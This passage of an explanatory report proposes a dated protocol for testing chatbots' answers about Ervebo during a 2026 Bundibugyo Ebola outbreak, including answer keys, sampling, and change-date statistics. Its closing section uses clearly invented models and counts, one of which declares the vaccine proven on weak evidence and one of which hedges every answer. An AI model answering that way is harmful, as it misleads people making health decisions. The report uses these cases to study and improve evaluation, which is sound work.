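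Hopeful statements are another source of error. On August 7 the head of the vaccine alliance Gavi said she was encouraged that Ervebo "could help reduce severe illness and deaths" (Gavi, 2026). The next day, *WHO clears path for Ebola vaccine trial as Bundibugyo outbreak surges* (Omollo, 2026) reported that the WHO had stressed that the trial recommendation was not proof that the vaccine works. Later in August the WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, announced doses for a trial and for health and frontline workers, according to the Czech Institute of Molecular Genetics. Offering doses to health workers did not mean the vaccine was proven. CEPI's *New studies to test whether existing Ebola vaccines can generate immune responses* explains that the plan was to vaccinate priority groups under a protocol.

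An answer key for this epidemic therefore needs several questions, because the most obvious one has had the same answer throughout.

| Question | Jun 1 | Sep 5 | Nov 1 | Dec 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ervebo protect people against Bundibugyo virus? | Unproven | Unproven, but animal results are hopeful | Unproven, trial under way | Unproven, trial under way |
| Does the WHO recommend Ervebo here outside research? | No | No | No | No |
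| Has Tumaini begun giving people Ervebo? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has Tumaini begun giving people a vaccine designed for this virus? | No | No | No | Yes |

In the first row, "unproven" stays correct, but a good reply should include more each time. A December 1 reply that mentioned only the macaque studies would give the right verdict but omit the trial, which someone in Bunia might be able to join.

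If the results show that Ervebo prevents deaths but not infections, both "yes" and "no" could be defensible answers to whether it "protects" people. The answer key should have separate claims for death, illness and spread, each with an effect size, as with hydroxychloroquine.

Finally, a model may answer about the wrong virus. Someone in Bunia who asks "Is there a vaccine against Ebola?" will probably not mention Bundibugyo, and a model trained before May 2026 would have good reason to reply that Ervebo works very well. That is true of the virus in earlier epidemics. The reply needs its own label, such as "wrong virus", because it is neither a superseded answer nor an early guess about new evidence.

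### What people were asking in May

The WHO's African office tracks public questions through a network called AIRA. WHO Africa's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 1–15 May 2026* (2026) found that online conversation peaked sharply when Congo announced the outbreak on May 15. People asked where the disease came from, how it spread, what the symptoms were, and what to do if they suspected a case. News of an imported case in Uganda prompted questions about borders, travelers, markets and places of worship. Some people suspected that officials were exaggerating the outbreak to attract money ("Ebola business"), as many in Liberia had a decade earlier. Others asked whether care was free, or shared rumors about home remedies and tablets.

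That report does not list vaccines among the main concerns, so a benchmark about Ervebo alone would have missed most of what people wanted to know in the first days. But the reporting period ended on the day of the announcement, so the report covers only the start of the public reaction. Interest in vaccines may have grown after the August announcements, and an evaluator would need each later report to see whether and when it did.

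The answers to some of these questions changed. In May, there was no trial to mention in answer to "Is there a medicine for it?", but in July the WHO announced that the PARTNERS trial was enrolling patients to test two antiviral treatments. Other questions, such as whether people can catch Ebola from a sick person's body fluids, have answers stable enough to use as controls. Evaluators have to split the "Ebola business" rumor into separate claims before grading it, because the claim that the outbreak is invented is false, while a claim that a particular official has profited may be unproven. AIRA's report summarizes conversations by theme, so evaluators would have to get people's own wording from responders in Ituri and North Kivu.

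### Existing tests of chatbots on outbreaks

No published test appears to have graded chatbots against dated versions of official guidance during this epidemic or an earlier one. The University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT about measles during an outbreak, but a single round of questions can't show when answers change.

Hasan (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, tested four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on outbreak history instead. The models answered 100 questions about COVID-19, dengue, Nipah virus and chikungunya in Bangladesh. They had written the questions themselves from WHO reports and journal articles. A separate program compared each answer with the source passage and classified 32.8 percent of answers as contradicting the passage, 5.8 percent as clearly following from it, and the rest as neither.

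There are reasons to doubt those figures. The program classified none of GPT-4's answers as following from their sources, which suggests that it was measuring closeness to the passage more than truth. Part of the study's combined score also rests on judge ratings that Hasan invented because a data file was missing. Still, the 18 questions on which the models' answers differed most were all about COVID-19, and Hasan suggests that this is because guidance changed and the models had different knowledge cutoffs. The study used fixed reference passages and didn't repeat the questions over time, so it can't confirm this explanation.

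### A proposal for testing models during the epidemic

The protocol below is a proposal that nobody has tried. It combines the dated keys, rumor logs and paired questions from the earlier cases.

1. **Freeze the questions.** The team writes about a dozen questions before sampling begins, along with the evidence that would settle each one. It publishes a checksum of the file right away and the text only after the test, so that developers can't train on the questions and search tools can't find the key.
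2. **Keep every version of the key.** When advice changes, the team adds a dated row, as in the mask key, and keeps the old one. The latest recommendations need two dates, because the WHO issued them on November 25 but announced them on November 27.
3. **Sample every day.** Each question goes to each model five times a day in new conversations, with search and without. The team saves the full reply, the time, the model's stated version and any pages it cites.
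4. **Ask in several languages.** French, Swahili, Kinandé and English would be a sensible start. Native speakers should write each version from its meaning, because a literal translation can turn "may protect" into something firmer.
5. **Include control questions.** Their answers should stay the same throughout, and some should deserve a confident "yes".

Asking twelve questions in four languages, with and without search, and collecting five replies each time produces 480 replies per model per day. A judge model would have to grade most of them. To check that the judge hasn't changed, the team can have it regrade the same 200 old replies every week. Speakers of each language should also grade a sample by hand, since a judge may read hedges less reliably in Kinandé than in English.

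The evidence thresholds, which define *e* in the scheme used for airborne spread, are the most important to settle early. A strict threshold for "Ervebo prevents deaths" would require a randomized comparison whose confidence interval excludes zero effect. A looser one could accept an observational study. Filovirus CORC noted that more than 300,000 people in the affected parts of Congo had received Ervebo in earlier campaigns, so researchers could check whether fewer of them fall ill or die. But many were vaccinated over five years ago, so a disappointing result might mean only that protection had faded. The team also needs a threshold for failure, such as a confidence interval that rules out a reduction in deaths of a fifth or more.

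Unlike a replay of 2020, a live test gives the team a duty to report dangerous answers. If a model's answer to a nurse is that her vaccination makes protective equipment unnecessary, the team should warn the developer that day, even though the warning may change the answers being tested. The team can record the date of the warning and analyze later replies to that question separately.

### Estimating when a model's answers changed

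If a model's replies didn't vary by chance, its change date *a* would lie between the last day it gave the old answer and the first day it gave the new one. But they do vary, so a model may give the new answer once and then go back to the old one for a week.

Repeated samples help to tell chance from a real change. Let *p*₀ be the probability that a reply gives the new answer before the change and *p*₁ the probability afterward. If *x* of a day's *n* replies give the new answer, the day's results are

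(*p*₁/*p*₀)^*x* × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))^(*n* − *x*)

times as likely if the change has already happened as if it hasn't. With *p*₀ = 0.05 and *p*₁ = 0.95, this simplifies to 19^(2*x* − *n*). Three new answers out of five favor "already changed" by 19 to 1, and five out of five by about 2.5 million to 1.

The following counts are invented. They show how often one model replied that Tumaini had begun giving people Ervebo.

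| Date | New answers out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Nov 12 | 0 |
| Nov 13 | No samples |
| Nov 14 | No samples |
| Nov 15 | 3 |
| Nov 16 | 5 |

If every date was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 33 percent chance each that the new answer first appeared on November 13, 14 or 15, and about a 2 percent chance that it first appeared on November 16. The trial began on October 26, so the model's answer changed 18 to 20 days later, with a small chance of 21. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the two missing days. Asking once on each of them would have reduced it a lot, but even asking 100 times on November 15 would hardly have reduced it.

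The calculation treats the five replies as independent, which they may not be. If all five draw on the same stored search result, they provide closer to one reply's worth of evidence than five, and odds of 19 to 1 are too high. Spreading the samples over the day and across accounts should reduce this dependence. In a full analysis, the team would also estimate *p*₀ and *p*₁ from the data, which widens the range of dates.

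Developers can also replace a chatbot's model, standing instructions or search index without announcing it. The date when the answers changed is still valid, but the cause is uncertain. Comparing the different sets of replies narrows down the possible causes.

| What changed | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Only the replies with search | A new page or a change to the search tool |
| Replies with and without search, controls steady | A model with newer training data, or added instructions about the outbreak |
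| All replies, including the controls | A new model or new instructions that alter its answers generally |
| Only the grades, including those of the 200 old replies | A change in the judge |

Some developers offer dated versions of a model that are supposed to stay fixed. If one is tested alongside the public chatbot and only the chatbot's answers change, the questions and grading can't be the cause. Developers may also release an update to some users first. The share of new answers then rises over several days, and reporting the start and end of that rise is more accurate than reporting a single date.

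With a dozen questions in four languages, a few apparent changes will be due to chance. The controls show roughly how many to expect. If 2 of 40 control series seem to change, about 5 percent of the other series probably would too, even if no model had learned anything.

### Three invented models

In this example the answer key is real, but the models and their results are invented. A team samples three chatbots with search every day from August 1 to November 30, 2026, except November 13 and 14, which are lost to an outage. The table counts the days, out of the remaining 120, on which most of a model's five replies were correct.

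| Model | Does Ervebo protect against Bundibugyo virus? (unproven) | Has Tumaini begun giving people Ervebo? (yes from Oct 26) | Does Ervebo protect against Ebola virus? (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which lags | 120 | 102 | 120 |
| B, which declares success early | 12 | 119 | 120 |
| C, which hedges on everything | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Model A, whose change date was estimated above, was correct on 102 days, but 86 of those came before the trial began, when "no" was the right answer. From October 26 it was correct on only 16 of 34 days. An average over the whole period hides this lag, so the team should report the days before and after each change separately.

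Model C answers every question with "it may, but the evidence is uncertain". This is correct every day for the first question, where C ties with A. C would have had a perfect score if the test had asked only that question, which is the most natural one in this epidemic. As with hydroxychloroquine, a test can detect this hedging only if it includes questions with firm answers.

From August 13, Model B's answers stated that Ervebo protects against Bundibugyo virus, perhaps because of news about the trial recommendation. Its answers reflected the trial's start only one day late, so they keep up with the news well, but the model treats a decision to test the vaccine as evidence that the vaccine works. By November 30, its answers had made this claim without enough evidence for 109 days. That count is a minimum because *e* had not arrived and may never do so.

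If Tumaini finds that Ervebo prevents deaths, B's replies since August will be right about deaths under hindsight grading, but its August replies will still be too strong under as-of grading.
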